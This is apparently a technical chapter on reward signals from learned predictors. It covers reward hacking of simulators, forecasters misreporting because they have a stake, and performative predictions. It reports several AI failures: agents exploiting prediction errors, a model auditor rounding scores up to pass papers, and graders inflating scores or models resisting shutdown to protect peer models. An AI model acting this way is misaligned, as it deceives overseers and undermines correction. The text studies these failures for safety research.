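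*On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) shows that reward noise with an average of zero leaves the direction of a standard training update correct on average, and that simulating more trajectories reduces the variance the noise adds. This applies if the predictor makes a fresh error each time it evaluates a plan. But a learned predictor is likely to make much the same error each time it evaluates the same plan, and more trajectories can't average that out.

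*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026) reports a severe case in a battle game with ten heroes. An agent trained inside a learned simulation was winning a third of its real games on one side of the map. With further training, its real win rate fell to near zero within a few updates, while the simulation showed steady progress. The agent was learning to stop fighting, and no measurement inside the simulation revealed it. The predictor was well calibrated on its training data, but on the agent's own games it predicted 1.79 times as many fallen towers as there were.

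Exploitation of prediction errors isn't always noticeable. In *Dream-MPC* (2026), an agent that swings up a simulated two-link pendulum earned roughly what its predictor had forecast. The researchers suggest that short forecasts and replanning after every step help. Neither safeguard is available for a repair that has to last a year.

### Scoring the predictor on the decisions it supports

One remedy is to train the predictor to get right the details that affect what an agent does. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond State Consistency*, did this for predictors of web pages and text games. Their Behavior Consistency Reward uses records of what an agent saw and what it did next. Let $s$ be the real page, $\hat s$ the predicted page and $a$ the recorded next action. A separate language model, the reference agent, stays fixed during training and assigns the action an average log-probability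 per token, $\ell$. The predictor's reward is

$$R = -\left|\,\ell(a \mid \hat s) - \ell(a \mid s)\,\right|,$$

which is highest when the recorded action is as likely after the predicted page as after the real one. The absolute value matters, because it penalises pages that make the right action too obvious as well as pages that hide it.

Huang and colleagues first compared the effects of removing irrelevant products from a shopping page and removing the product that the agent was about to click. A text-matching F1 score, like the one in RLVR-World, was higher for the page without the target product (0.96 against 0.80). The new reward, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was lower for that page (0.10 against 0.76).

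They then took a predictor that had already learned to imitate real pages and trained it further with this reward. To test it, they let agents work in the predicted environment and replayed the same actions in the real one. An agent built on the small model Qwen3-8B could solve only 29 of the 200 tasks in the real shop. Replaying its actions from the simulated shop solved 34.5% of those 29 tasks before the further training and 48.3% after it, a gain of four tasks. For GPT-5, the share rose from 73% to 74%.

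The reduction in false successes is more convincing. An agent with a very small language model appeared to solve 85 of 200 text-adventure tasks in the original predictor's simulation of the game, but none of those solutions worked in the real game. With the retrained predictor, it appeared to solve 19. If these predictions had set the rewards, the original predictor would have rewarded the agent for 85 failures. The benefit for planning was small. When agents used the predictor to compare actions in the shop, success rose from 24.0% to 25.5% for one agent (three more tasks) and from 26.0% to 26.5% for another (one more task). Huang and colleagues trained each version only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

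This training also weakens the incentive to report the outcome truthfully. A false page gets the full score if the reference agent is as likely to take the recorded action after seeing it as after seeing the true one. Another agent might depend on the details the predictor got wrong, and a person who reads the page would be misinformed.

### Predicting the reward directly

*Predict the Reward, Not the World* proposes predicting rewards without first predicting outcomes. A World Reward Model takes the task and the candidate actions as input and estimates how well each action would do, or which would do best.

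A predictor computes its simulated log from the task and the program, so the log adds no evidence about the winner. The best possible direct chooser is therefore at least as good as any method that simulates first. Simulation can also add errors at each stage. If each stage of a 30-stage process may be off by 0.01, the predicted reward may be off by as much as 0.3. But this theorem compares ideal choosers, and a real network may still find the answer more easily by working through the steps.

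The researchers built such a model, called ForeCritic, from a language model with nine billion parameters. They trained it on 5,000 pairs of machine-learning programs, labelled by which program did better when run. It picked the better program in 79.4% of 12,438 other pairs, and in 71.5% of the 501 pairs where neither program had appeared in training. General-purpose language models were right between 53% and 62% of the time. All 26 tasks appeared in the training data, so these figures don't show how well ForeCritic would do on a new kind of task.

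They also put ForeCritic into three programming agents. AIDE and ML-Master normally run every candidate program, and ForeAgent normally asks a language model to choose. For comparison, they tried Jev, a fast selector that is right on only 56% of pairs:

| Agent | Original score | Score with Jev | Score with ForeCritic | Average time, original and ForeCritic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 0.600 | 0.499 | 0.599 | 3,164 s and 725 s |
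| ML-Master | 0.616 | 0.484 | 0.609 | 3,711 s and 497 s |
| ForeAgent | 0.527 | 0.472 | 0.607 | 4,111 s and 884 s |

Each score averages one run on each of ten tasks, so small differences mean little. Still, the direct predictor saved most of the time with almost no loss in quality, and the near-chance selector lowered all three scores.

ForeCritic estimates which program is more likely to win, but that program doesn't always have the higher expected reward. If one program always scores 0.6, and another scores 0.61 with probability 0.51 and otherwise 0, the second wins more often but has an expected score of 0.31. An agent trained on win probabilities would learn to prefer the second program. A model that predicts the score avoids this problem, but the researchers did not build one.

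Direct prediction has another drawback for a developer who worries about honesty. A person who evaluates a predicted outcome can read that a repair will hold but will cut off water to a hospital, and lower the reward. If the predictor outputs only a number, such as 0.8, the person can't see that problem. With direct prediction, the developer also has to collect new labels whenever the goal changes, whereas a predicted outcome can be given to a new evaluator.

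The predictor's output now also determines the agent's reward almost directly. If some flaw in training lets the predictor gain from high rewards, it only has to raise one number. A predictor of outcomes would have to describe a false outcome that the evaluator likes, and somebody might notice. The direct method therefore suits tasks like the programming one, where the agent runs the chosen program at the end and gets a real score. For repairs that nobody will check for a year, it is worth predicting the outcome so that people can inspect the prediction, even if a direct predictor would be more accurate.

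### Penalising uncertainty

Developers can also lower the reward for plans that the predictor is unsure about:

$$\tilde r = \hat r - \lambda u.$$

Here $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, $u$ measures the uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A common measure of uncertainty is how much several predictors trained on the same data disagree. In the example of the 100 poorly understood repairs and the routine one, suppose $u$ equals the typical size of the error. With $\lambda = 3$, the best-looking of the 100 gets $0.65 - 0.30 = 0.35$ and the routine repair gets $0.50 - 0.06 = 0.44$. The agent now usually chooses the routine repair, which is the better one.

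This works only if $u$ is large where the predictor is wrong. It also does nothing about a plan whose bad outcome the predictor forecasts with confidence, unless the evaluator marks that outcome down. Wang tested a penalty for disagreement as a way to stop the robot from crashing, and compared it with other additions to the planner's cost. These are the collision rates over 200 episodes at the strongest setting:

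| Addition to the planner's cost | Collisions |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| Disagreement between predictions | 34% |
| Collision risk, learned from past crashes | 14% |
| Time to collision | 11% |
| Distance to the nearest obstacle | 1% |

Disagreement correlated only weakly (0.108) with closeness to an obstacle. Near moving obstacles the correlation was slightly negative, because once the robot had seen an obstacle, the predictor could forecast its path quite well. The penalty therefore steered the robot towards predictable places, including some where a crash was predictable. The increase from 26% to 34% is only 16 extra crashes, which is weak evidence that the penalty does harm, but the penalty clearly didn't help.

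The 14% result is the most relevant to other tasks. It came from a small network trained on about 50,000 recorded moments, each labelled by whether a crash followed. The distance measure did much better, but it relied on the obstacles' current positions, and few tasks provide such a direct measurement of danger. Wang limits the conclusion to settings where the agent can't see everything and a small change of course can cause a crash, and says that uncertainty penalties give more sensible results elsewhere. The experiment also used the uncertainty penalty in place of a missing collision penalty, so it is a weak test of whether uncertainty penalties prevent exploitation.

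Zhu and colleagues compare the uncertainty with the benefit at stake. Their rule keeps the agent's usual action unless

$$S - B - \xi > 0,$$

where $S$ is the predicted advantage of the new action, $B$ is a bound on how far the predictor's errors could distort that advantage, and $\xi$ allows for error in estimating $S$ from a limited number of simulations. They set $B$ from past cases where they know the true advantage, so that it covers, say, 95% of the errors. A repair with a predicted advantage of 0.25 would fail the test if errors of 0.3 were common.

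In small artificial environments, the rule reduced harmful uses of the predictor from 5.1% to 0.3% of 11,520 requests. Zhu and colleagues then tested it on language-model agents that call software tools. A predictor proposed changes to the agents' calls and forecast the results. For an agent built on Llama-3.1-8B, average success across three benchmarks was 63.5% without the predictor, 50.8% when the agent accepted every change, and 91.6% when it used the rule to choose which of the same changes to accept.

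The 95% guarantee limits harmful accepted changes to 5% of all requests, not 5% of accepted changes. If the rule accepts only one request in ten, half of the accepted changes could be harmful without exceeding that limit. The guarantee also depends on new requests resembling the past cases, and an agent that trains against the predictor will gradually make them different. Small advantages are also harder to confirm, since halving the advantage that the rule has to detect takes about four times as much data.

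### Retraining on the outcomes of chosen actions

When the agent's behaviour has moved away from the training data, the most direct remedy is to carry out some of its chosen actions and train the predictor on the results. The agent in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* recovered this way. Its developers kept retraining the predictor on the agent's newest real games, which corrected its predictions in the situations the agent was now reaching. They also penalised the agent for moving far from the best version so far, and replaced that version only when a new one won real games.

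Dreamer's repeating cycle does the same thing. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes DayDreamer, which runs that cycle on physical robots. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes WoVR, which trains the predictor and the policy together and starts its simulations from selected recorded frames, so that errors have fewer steps to build up. The survey adds that developers who filter simulated experience face a trade-off, because a strict filter discards useful practice and a loose one admits situations the model can't predict.

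Retraining may need many rounds. In the example with 100 equal plans, suppose the town tries the plan with a report of 0.65 often enough to learn that it holds only 40% of the time. If the predictor learns nothing about the other plans from this, the agent moves to the plan with the next-highest report, about 0.61. Retraining takes fewer rounds if the predictor can learn what the overrated plans have in common.

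The new data also correct overestimates but not underestimates. If the predictor reports 0.2 for a plan that would hold with probability 0.7, the agent doesn't propose it and nobody finds out. Zhu and colleagues prove the related result that records of an agent's actions can't always show whether a poor outcome came from its decision rule or its predictor, because the answer may depend on actions it never tried. A developer therefore has to test some plans the agent would not have chosen. For the water network, each of those tests takes a year and may leave a street without water.

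## When the predictor gains from the reward it triggers

Suppose the predictor receives some of the agent's reward in addition to its accuracy score. In the water example, the agent's reward equals the probability the predictor reports, so exaggerating that probability lowers the predictor's score but increases its reward. How far it exaggerates depends on how much the reward counts relative to the score.

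### A gain that rises with the report

Give the predictor its quadratic score plus $w$ times the probability it reports. With a belief of $p$ and a report of $q$, it expects

$$-p(1-p) - (q-p)^2 + wq.$$

The slope in $q$ is $w - 2(q-p)$, so the best report is

$$q = p + \frac{w}{2}.$$

With $w = 0.2$, a predictor that believes 0.4 reports 0.5. The exaggeration lowers its score by 0.01 and raises its reward by 0.02. A smaller stake produces a smaller exaggeration, but any positive stake produces some, because the loss in score grows with the square of the exaggeration while the gain in reward grows in proportion to it.

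Under the logarithmic score, the same calculation gives

$$q - p = w\,q(1-q),$$

and a belief of 0.4 becomes a report of about 0.45. This looks twice as good, but it is mostly a matter of units, since doubling the quadratic score would also bring the report down to 0.45. The two rules really differ on rare events. If the predictor believes that a main has a 0.01 chance of bursting and gains from a higher number, it reports 0.11 under the quadratic score and only about 0.0125 under the logarithmic one.

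If $w$ is the same for every plan, the agent's training suffers little. Beliefs of 0.4 and 0.5 become reports of 0.5 and 0.6, so the agent still learns to propose the better plan. Near the top of the scale, however, beliefs of 0.92 and 0.98 both become reports of 1, and the agent can't learn from them which plan is better. Stakes that differ between plans can also reverse the ranking. If the predictor still believes 0.4 and 0.5 but has a stake of 0.4 in the first repair and none in the rival plan, it reports 0.6 and 0.5, and the agent learns to propose the worse repair.

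### Approval at a threshold

Now suppose the town approves a plan if the report is at least 0.5, and approval is worth $B$ to the predictor whether or not the repair holds. If the predictor's belief is below 0.5, it has only two reports worth considering. The truth costs no score and wins no approval. A report of exactly 0.5 is the cheapest one that wins approval, and under the quadratic score it costs $(0.5-p)^2$. Misreporting therefore pays when

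$$B > (0.5-p)^2.$$

At a belief of 0.4, the right-hand side is 0.01, so the predictor will misreport its belief if the left-hand side is any larger. For comparison, the best and worst possible quadratic scores differ by 1. Using the logarithmic score would raise the threshold for misreporting to about 0.02.

A predictor with any belief between $0.5 - \sqrt{B}$ and 0.5 now reports 0.5, so reports cluster there. That range starts at 0.4 when $B = 0.01$ and at about 0.28 when $B = 0.05$. A predictor with a lower belief reports it honestly because it would lose too much score by reporting 0.5, and one with a belief above 0.5 gets approval without misreporting.

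The damage is limited if the town sets the threshold where it is indifferent between approving and rejecting a plan. Suppose the town gains 0.5 from a repair that holds and loses 0.5 from one that fails. Approving a plan then has an expected value of $p - 0.5$, which is only slightly negative when the belief $p$ is just under 0.5. With $B = 0.05$, the largest expected loss from a wrongly approved plan is 0.22. If beliefs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average loss per plan is $B/2$, or 0.025.

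However, reports can cluster at a threshold even when the predictor has no stake in the outcome. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026), which proposes a format for research papers that AI agents can use directly, describes a language model that audited 23 papers in this format. For 17 of them, the model rounded its overall mean up just enough to reach the acceptance threshold. It had no obvious stake in their acceptance, so this may only be a habit of rounding up. The paper recommends that the model list its findings and that a fixed rule compute the verdict from the list. That would stop the rounding, but a predictor with a real stake could bias the findings instead.

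### Deducting the gain

In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) worked out which payments restore the incentive to tell the truth. In his example, a mayor asks a weather forecaster about the chance of rain before deciding whether to hold a ceremony in the park or in a rented banquet hall owned by a relative of the forecaster.

Let $d(q)$ be the decision that follows a report of $q$, and let $b(d, y)$ be what the forecaster gains from decision $d$ when the outcome is $y$. The decision maker controls only the compensation $C(q, y)$. The forecaster cares about the sum, which Boutilier calls the net score:

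$$N(q, y) = C(q, y) + b(d(q), y).$$

A compensation rule is proper if the truthful report always gives the highest expected net score. Boutilier's theorem says that this holds exactly when

$$C(q, y) = S(q, y) - b(d(q), y),$$

where $S$ is an ordinary proper scoring rule, built from the tangents of some convex curve $G$. The compensation is strictly proper exactly when $G$ is strictly convex.

To prove this, first suppose the decision maker subtracts $b$ from the payment. The forecaster's own gain adds it back, leaving $S$, under which a truthful report is best. Conversely, suppose a truthful report is best under some compensation rule. Then the net score, which is the payment plus the forecaster's gain, depends on the report and the outcome, and truth maximizes its expected value. The net score is therefore a proper scoring rule, which must come from a convex curve. So every proper compensation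 rule must include the deduction, although the decision maker can choose the curve.

For the water repair with $B = 0.05$, the developer pays the quadratic score and takes off 0.05 whenever the town approves the plan. A predictor that believes 0.4 expects:

| Report | Town approves? | Expected score | Net score without deduction | Net score with deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | No | −0.24 | −0.24 | −0.24 |
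| 0.5 | Yes | −0.25 | −0.20 | −0.25 |
| 0.6 | Yes | −0.28 | −0.23 | −0.28 |

The best report is 0.5 without the deduction and 0.4 with it. The deduction can also depend on the outcome. In the version of the paper published in 2012, Boutilier describes a division head who gains influence if the company develops her product but loses it if the product then fails. The company would have to deduct the influence she gains and compensate her for the influence she loses.

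The predictor doesn't need to know the threshold, because the developer can announce $S$ and promise to subtract whatever the predictor gains from the town's decision. But the developer has to learn the outcome whatever the town decides. The developer can see whether it rains wherever the mayor holds the ceremony, but can't see whether a repair would have held if the town rejects it. The example works only if somebody also tests rejected repairs, say on a spare length of pipe.

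### Paying enough to take part

A truthful forecaster can lose money under a proper compensation rule. In the example, a predictor certain that the repair will fail expects a payment of 0, and any other predictor expects a negative payment. Boutilier therefore adds two conditions. Let $\bar b(d, p)$ be the expected gain from decision $d$ under belief $p$.

Weak participation requires that a truthful forecaster never expects to pay the decision maker:

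$$G(p) \ge \bar b(d(p), p) \quad \text{for every } p.$$

Strong participation requires that the forecaster never does better by staying silent and hoping for its favourite decision:

$$G(p) \ge \max_d \bar b(d, p) \quad \text{for every } p.$$

The developer can meet either condition by adding a flat fee to every payment, which doesn't change the best report. With the threshold at 0.5, both conditions require a fee of 0.30, because a predictor that believes the probability is 0.5 expects to lose 0.25 in score and 0.05 in the deduction. If the threshold were 0.8, a fee of 0.25 would be enough for weak participation, but strong participation would still require 0.30. With a fee of 0.25, a predictor that believed the probability was 0.5 would have a net score of 0, and would prefer to stay silent if it expected the town to approve the plan without a forecast.

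The smallest reward that ensures strong participation is the difference between what the predictor would gain from its favourite decision and what it gains from the decision taken. In this example, the rule gives the predictor 0.05 for each rejected plan and nothing for an approved one. The rule is proper but useless here, since the predictor ends up with a total of 0.05 whatever it reports.

Boutilier concludes that decision makers should look for experts who want much the same decisions as they do, have little at stake, or can be made to give a forecast. The last option usually applies to an AI system, since a developer doesn't have to persuade a model to accept training. A flat fee would also cost nothing, because the score is just a number in a training algorithm.

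### A stake known only roughly

The theorem requires the developer to know the stake exactly. Boutilier also analysed the case in which the decision maker knows each possible gain only to within an interval of width $\delta$, and deducts an estimate from inside that interval. The forecaster can then gain at most $2\delta$ by misreporting. The gain is largest when the estimate is $\delta$ too low for the decision the forecaster wants and $\delta$ too high for the decision an honest report would lead to. If the decision maker always uses the same point of each interval, such as the lower end, the two errors differ by at most $\delta$, so the forecaster can gain at most $\delta$.

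The curve $G$ then limits the size of the lie. If its second derivative is at least $m$ everywhere, a misreport costs at least $\tfrac{m}{2}(q-p)^2$. No forecaster will pay more for a lie than it can gain, so

$$|q-p| \le \sqrt{\frac{4\delta}{m}} \qquad \text{or, with the same point of each interval,} \qquad |q-p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{m}}.$$

For the quadratic score $m$ is 2, and the second limit is simply $\sqrt{\delta}$.

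Suppose the developer knows only that approval is worth between 0.045 and 0.05 to the predictor, and deducts 0.045. The true value is 0.05, so a stake of 0.005 remains. A predictor that believes 0.4 now reports 0.4, because it would lose 0.01 by raising its report to the threshold. A predictor whose belief is between about 0.43 and 0.5 still reports 0.5. The largest misreport is $\sqrt{0.005} \approx 0.07$, exactly the limit in the formula.

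The deduction removed nine-tenths of the stake but only about two-thirds of the range in which the predictor lies, which was 0.28 to 0.5 before the deduction. The town's average loss still fell by nine-tenths, from 0.025 to 0.0025, because the remaining lies are about repairs just below the threshold, where a wrong approval does little harm. If the developer overestimates the stake, the predictor reports too low instead. With a deduction of 0.055, it loses 0.005 with every approval, so it reports just under 0.5 for repairs that it believes have up to a 0.57 chance of holding.

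Boutilier points out that the score has to penalize misreports heavily only near the thresholds, since elsewhere a small misreport doesn't change the decision. He suggests choosing a curve that bends most there, especially where the wrong decision would do a lot of damage. The zero-one score, whose curve bends only at 0.5, is an extreme case. If the developer adds a tenth of this score to the quadratic score, a predictor whose belief is $x$ below the threshold loses $x^2 + 0.2x$ in expected score by reporting the threshold instead. With a remaining stake of 0.005, this shrinks the dishonest range from 0.07 to about 0.02.

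### Larger scores and hidden thresholds

A developer who doesn't know the stake can increase the reward for accuracy. Multiplying the quadratic score by $k$ changes the best report under the linear stake to $p + w/(2k)$ and reduces the dishonest range below a threshold to $\sqrt{B/k}$. With $B = 0.05$ and $k = 10$, the range is again 0.07, so a tenfold score has the same effect as deducting nine-tenths of the stake. The developer needs only an upper limit on $B$ to choose $k$. But the range never shrinks to zero, and if the developer checks only one forecast in ten, a tenfold score has no advantage because the expected score is the same as the original score with every forecast checked.

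Keeping the decision rule secret also reduces the incentive to misreport, though Boutilier stresses that it doesn't remove it. Suppose the predictor thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7. Each extra 0.01 in the report then raises the chance of approval by 0.025. With $B = 0.05$, this is the linear stake again, with $w = 0.125$, so a belief of 0.4 becomes a report of about 0.46. If the true threshold is 0.5, the town wrongly approves only plans with beliefs between about 0.44 and 0.5.

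This protection is unlikely to last in training. If a predictor submits thousands of reports and gains from each approval, training will adjust it towards reports that win approval, even if no one has told it the threshold.

The town could also decide partly at random, with a higher chance of approval for higher reports. Boutilier argues that a sufficiently curved score could then make the predictor report truthfully, but leaves the full analysis for later. Judging by the formula for the linear stake, some exaggeration would probably remain, since the predictor still gains a little from every increase in its report. The town would also have to approve some plans that it expects to fail.

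### What a trained model has at stake

Boutilier assumes that the stake is roughly known, and defends this by pointing out that in ordinary companies a chief strategy officer always has some idea of what a division head would gain from a project. A developer has no such idea about a trained model, unless the stake is a term in the training code. In that case the developer can delete the term, which is simpler than compensating for it. The harder case is a tendency the model has picked up in training, such as favouring whoever it is assessing, because the developer can't look up the value of $B$.

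Boutilier mentions that a decision maker could infer limits on an expert's stake from its past behaviour. For the water repairs, the developer could look at how often the repairs held for plans that got a report of exactly 0.5. If the beliefs behind those reports are spread evenly over the dishonest range, the average probability of success is $0.5 - \sqrt{B}/2$, so a success rate of 45% would suggest that $B$ is about 0.01. A predictor that was honest but overconfident about middling plans could produce the same rate, so the developer would also have to move the threshold to 0.6 and check whether the reports then clustered at 0.6.

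An estimate of a model's stake in a decision may not carry over to new situations. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) found that leading language models resisted their own shutdown more strongly when another model was present. If a model's stake depends on such details, a deduction set in advance to offset it will often be the wrong size.

The deduction also has to be made from something that affects the model. During training, subtracting 0.05 from the reward changes which behaviour the algorithm reinforces. After training, there may be no reward to subtract from, and a promise in the prompt to deduct the model's gain only adds text to its input.

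### Telling a judge what its verdict will cause

The best direct evidence on whether language models have such stakes comes from models that grade other models' answers. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) collected 1,520 responses of four kinds: good answers, subtly harmful or misleading ones, refusals and openly harmful ones. Three language models judged each response as safe or unsafe under four system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before the question), for a total of 18,240 judgments. One prompt said only that the model was a helpful assistant. The other three added that low-scoring models would be retrained, that they would be permanently removed from use, or that high-scoring models would be deployed to millions of people.

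On the study's two safety benchmarks, the largest effects were on the subtly harmful answers to questions from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The table shows the share that each judge called unsafe:

| Judge | No consequence | Retraining | Removal | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 31.3% |

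Gupta and colleagues conclude that judges become lenient when they know what depends on their verdicts. For each judge and consequence, they report an average shift of between 2.2 and 3.5 percentage points across the two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and WildGuard. The averages from their detailed results are smaller, between 0.3 and 2.6 points. The shift averages 2.7 points on HarmBench and 0.5 on WildGuard.

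The significance test has a similar problem. It counts 58 of 72 comparisons as lenient, including those with no change. In the detailed results, the share called unsafe fell in 46 comparisons, stayed the same in 10 and rose in 16, 13 of them on WildGuard. Some shifts were larger on the third benchmark, which measures general quality, but they went in both directions. DeepSeek-V3 became up to 12.5 points more lenient towards flawed answers and up to 11.3 points harsher towards refusals.

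The design is a bigger problem than the arithmetic, because no prompt added a notice of the same length that stated no consequence. The prompts with consequences were longer than the neutral one, and only they mentioned an important evaluation, so any official-sounding addition might have had the same effect. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a study of how hints bias judges, included a placebo of matching length. A note that named a source but asserted nothing influenced the judges about as much as the placebo did, while a confident claim influenced them far more. Hints also had about twice as much effect in the system prompt, where Gupta and colleagues stated the consequences, as in the middle of the material under review.

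Gupta and colleagues expected the promise of deployment to make the judges stricter, and call it a paradox that the judges became more lenient. But a judge that favoured the model under assessment would be lenient in all three cases, since a good verdict lets the model avoid retraining, avoid removal or get deployed. So would a judge that reacted to the extra text and ignored its meaning. Telling these explanations apart would have required a case in which a good verdict harms the assessed model, and the experiment didn't include one.

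They also searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for signs that it had noticed the consequences, and found none in 4,560 judgments. They conclude that the bias is invisible to anyone who reads the reasoning. However, the search terms included "production", "permanently" and "consequence", which should turn up now and then in any long discussion of harmful answers, so a count of zero may mean that the search didn't work.

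Ordinary design choices also affect a judge's verdicts. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, compared prompts, rating scales and models. They found most judges reliable on average, with a mean deviation of 0.11 points on a scale from 1 to 7, but warn that these choices, especially the choice of model, can still matter. An average shift of one or two percentage points is hard to attribute to a stake without ruling out such influences.

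Experiments where the judge has a history with the model it grades provide stronger evidence of a stake. Potter and colleagues found that leading models sometimes acted to protect another model from shutdown without being asked. In one of their tests, which closely resembles the threshold example, a model grades another model's answers, and a score below a set line means shutdown. The answers were bad enough to fail, but some graders inflated the score. A replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, found the same tendency, and it was stronger when the two models had worked together well. The tendency was about as strong when a low score would get a human employee fired, so it isn't specifically loyalty to other AI systems. The replication used 50 runs per condition, which is enough to confirm the direction of the effect but not its size.

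None of these experiments measures $w$ or $B$. The judges assessed finished work and earned no score for accuracy, so nobody can tell how much accuracy they would have given up for the verdict they preferred. No one seems to have published an experiment in 2025 or 2026 in which a language-model forecaster is told what its forecast will cause and its forecasts are then compared with real outcomes. A sound experiment of this kind would need a placebo notice, a repeat of the neutral prompt to measure random variation, and a case in which a high forecast harms the agent. It would also need at least two thresholds, because a predictor with a stake should exaggerate most just below whichever threshold is in force.

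## Predictions that change what they predict

A predictor with no stake in the agent's reward can still gain by misreporting. If its report affects the outcome, it can raise its accuracy score by steering events towards outcomes that are easier to predict.

A report used as a reward can affect the outcome through the agent's training and through people who read the report. In training, if the predictor rates a type of repair highly, the agent learns to propose it more often, the town's crews get more practice at it, and more of those repairs hold. People who read the report may also act on it. A town may give its best crew to the repairs with the best prospects, which helps a high report come true. Or it may reinforce the pipes whose repairs look likely to fail, which makes a low report wrong.

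A forecast is performative if it changes the probability of the outcome it predicts. Let $f(x)$ be the probability that the repair will hold once the predictor has reported $x$. After reporting $x$, a well-informed predictor has belief $f(x)$, so its belief depends on its report. The report is honest if it equals this belief, $x = f(x)$. Such an $x$ is called a fixed point of $f$.

### Steering towards certainty

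Suppose a repair holds with probability 0.6 if the predictor reports 0.6, and any other report pulls the probability part of the way towards itself:

$$f(x) = 0.6 + a(x - 0.6).$$

The number $a$ is the strength of the influence. At $a = 0$ the report changes nothing, and at $a = 1$ every report comes true. Anywhere in between, 0.6 is the only fixed point. Under the quadratic score, the predictor expects

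$$-f(x)\bigl(1-f(x)\bigr) - \bigl(x-f(x)\bigr)^2.$$

The first term is a penalty for uncertainty and the second a penalty for error. With an ordinary forecast, the predictor can't do anything about the first term. Now it can reduce that penalty by pushing $f(x)$ away from one half. A report slightly above 0.6 makes the outcome more predictable and costs almost nothing in error. The best report is

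$$x = 0.6 + \frac{0.1a}{1-2a}$$

until it reaches 1 at $a = 4/9$, and it stays at 1 for any stronger influence.

| Influence $a$ | Best report | True probability | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.6125 | 0.0375 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At $a = 0.5$, a report of 0.6 would have been exactly correct, but its expected score is −0.24, which is worse than the −0.20 expected from a false report of certainty. With stronger influence the error shrinks again, because the report moves the actual probability closer to the reported one.

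In this example the exaggeration helps the town because more repairs hold, but it does harm when the fixed point is below one half. If the fixed point is 0.4 and $a$ is 0.5, the best report is 0, which lowers the probability that the repair holds from 0.4 to 0.2. This report is best for the predictor because a likely failure is easier to predict than something close to a coin toss.

The distortion can also mislead the agent. The repair with $a = 0.4$ gets a report of 0.8 but holds with probability 0.68. Suppose a rival plan holds with probability 0.7 whatever the predictor reports. The predictor honestly reports 0.7 for that plan, so the agent learns to propose the repair, even though it is less likely to hold.

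### The size of the error

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that changing the scoring rule doesn't generally solve this problem. For any strictly proper rule and any fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, they construct an influence for which that point is the only correct report but another report scores higher. The influence is close to $a = 1$, so almost any report nearly comes true, and the predictor loses little accuracy by choosing one that makes the outcome easy to predict.

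They also show that such cases are typical. If $f$ is drawn at random from a sufficiently smooth distribution, then with probability 1 no report strictly between 0 and 1 is both optimal and a fixed point. To see why, let $G$ again be the expected score of a truthful forecast when reports have no influence. The expected score of a report $x$ is now $G(x) + G'(x)(f(x)-x)$, which has the slope

$$G''(x)\bigl(f(x)-x\bigr) + G'(x)f'(x).$$

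At a fixed point, the first term is zero. The second term is zero only if the report has no influence at that point or $G$ is flat there. Otherwise, the predictor gains by moving its report away from the fixed point. For the quadratic score, $G$ is flat only at one half.

If the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1, the slope there is zero, so the error is

$$x - f(x) = f'(x)\,\frac{G'(x)}{G''(x)}.$$

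The error grows with the influence $f'$ and with $G'$, which measures how much the predictor gains from a more predictable outcome. It shrinks as the curvature $G''$ grows. At $a = 0.25$ the formula gives $0.25 \times 0.3 / 2 = 0.0375$, as in the table. For any number of outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues prove an upper bound with the same three ingredients:

$$\lVert x - f(x)\rVert \le \frac{\lVert Df(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(x)\rVert}{\gamma}.$$

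Here $x$ is a list of probabilities, $\lVert Df(x)\rVert$ is the largest factor by which $f$ stretches a small change in the report, $g$ is the gradient of $G$, and $\gamma$ is the smallest curvature of $G$ in any direction. If the influence never exceeds some $L$ below 1, the distance between the best report and the only fixed point is at most the bound divided by $1-L$.

With two outcomes and the quadratic score, the error is at most $a/2$. It can reach that bound even when the influence is modest. For example, with $a = 0.25$ and a fixed point of about 0.83, the predictor reports certainty when the true probability is 0.875. Under the logarithmic score, the bound is about $0.22a$. In the example with $a = 0.5$, the best report under this score is about 0.82 and the true probability is about 0.71, so the logarithmic score reduces the error but doesn't remove it.

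Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts of five possible outcomes under the quadratic score, with randomly generated linear influences. In the 948 runs that finished, the distance between reported and true probabilities averaged 0.10, about the same as overstating one outcome's probability by 0.07 and understating another's by 0.07. The distance exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of these runs. The errors depended somewhat more on how far the fixed point was from equal probabilities for all outcomes than on the strength of the influence.

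These simulated reports had a lot of influence, with an average strength of about 0.56, judging by the lines the researchers fitted to their results. A forecast about one repair probably has far less effect on whether the pipe holds, so the simulations are better evidence that large errors are possible than that they are common.

### Scoring rules that limit the error

The formula for the error suggests choosing a curve whose slope is small everywhere compared with its curvature, which is possible when there are two outcomes. If $G(x) = e^{Kx}$, then $G'/G'' = 1/K$, so the error is at most $L/K$ when the influence is at most $L$. Oesterheld and colleagues use exponential rules of this kind to prove that a developer can make the error as small as desired.

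The drawback of this rule is a very uneven incentive. To keep the error below 0.01 when the influence may be as strong as 0.5, the developer needs $K = 50$. The same small misreport then lowers the predictor's expected score about 4,000 times as much at a belief of two thirds as at a belief of one half. A model trained with this rule may learn to report a belief of two thirds precisely but not a belief of one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this defect, and that the imbalance grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

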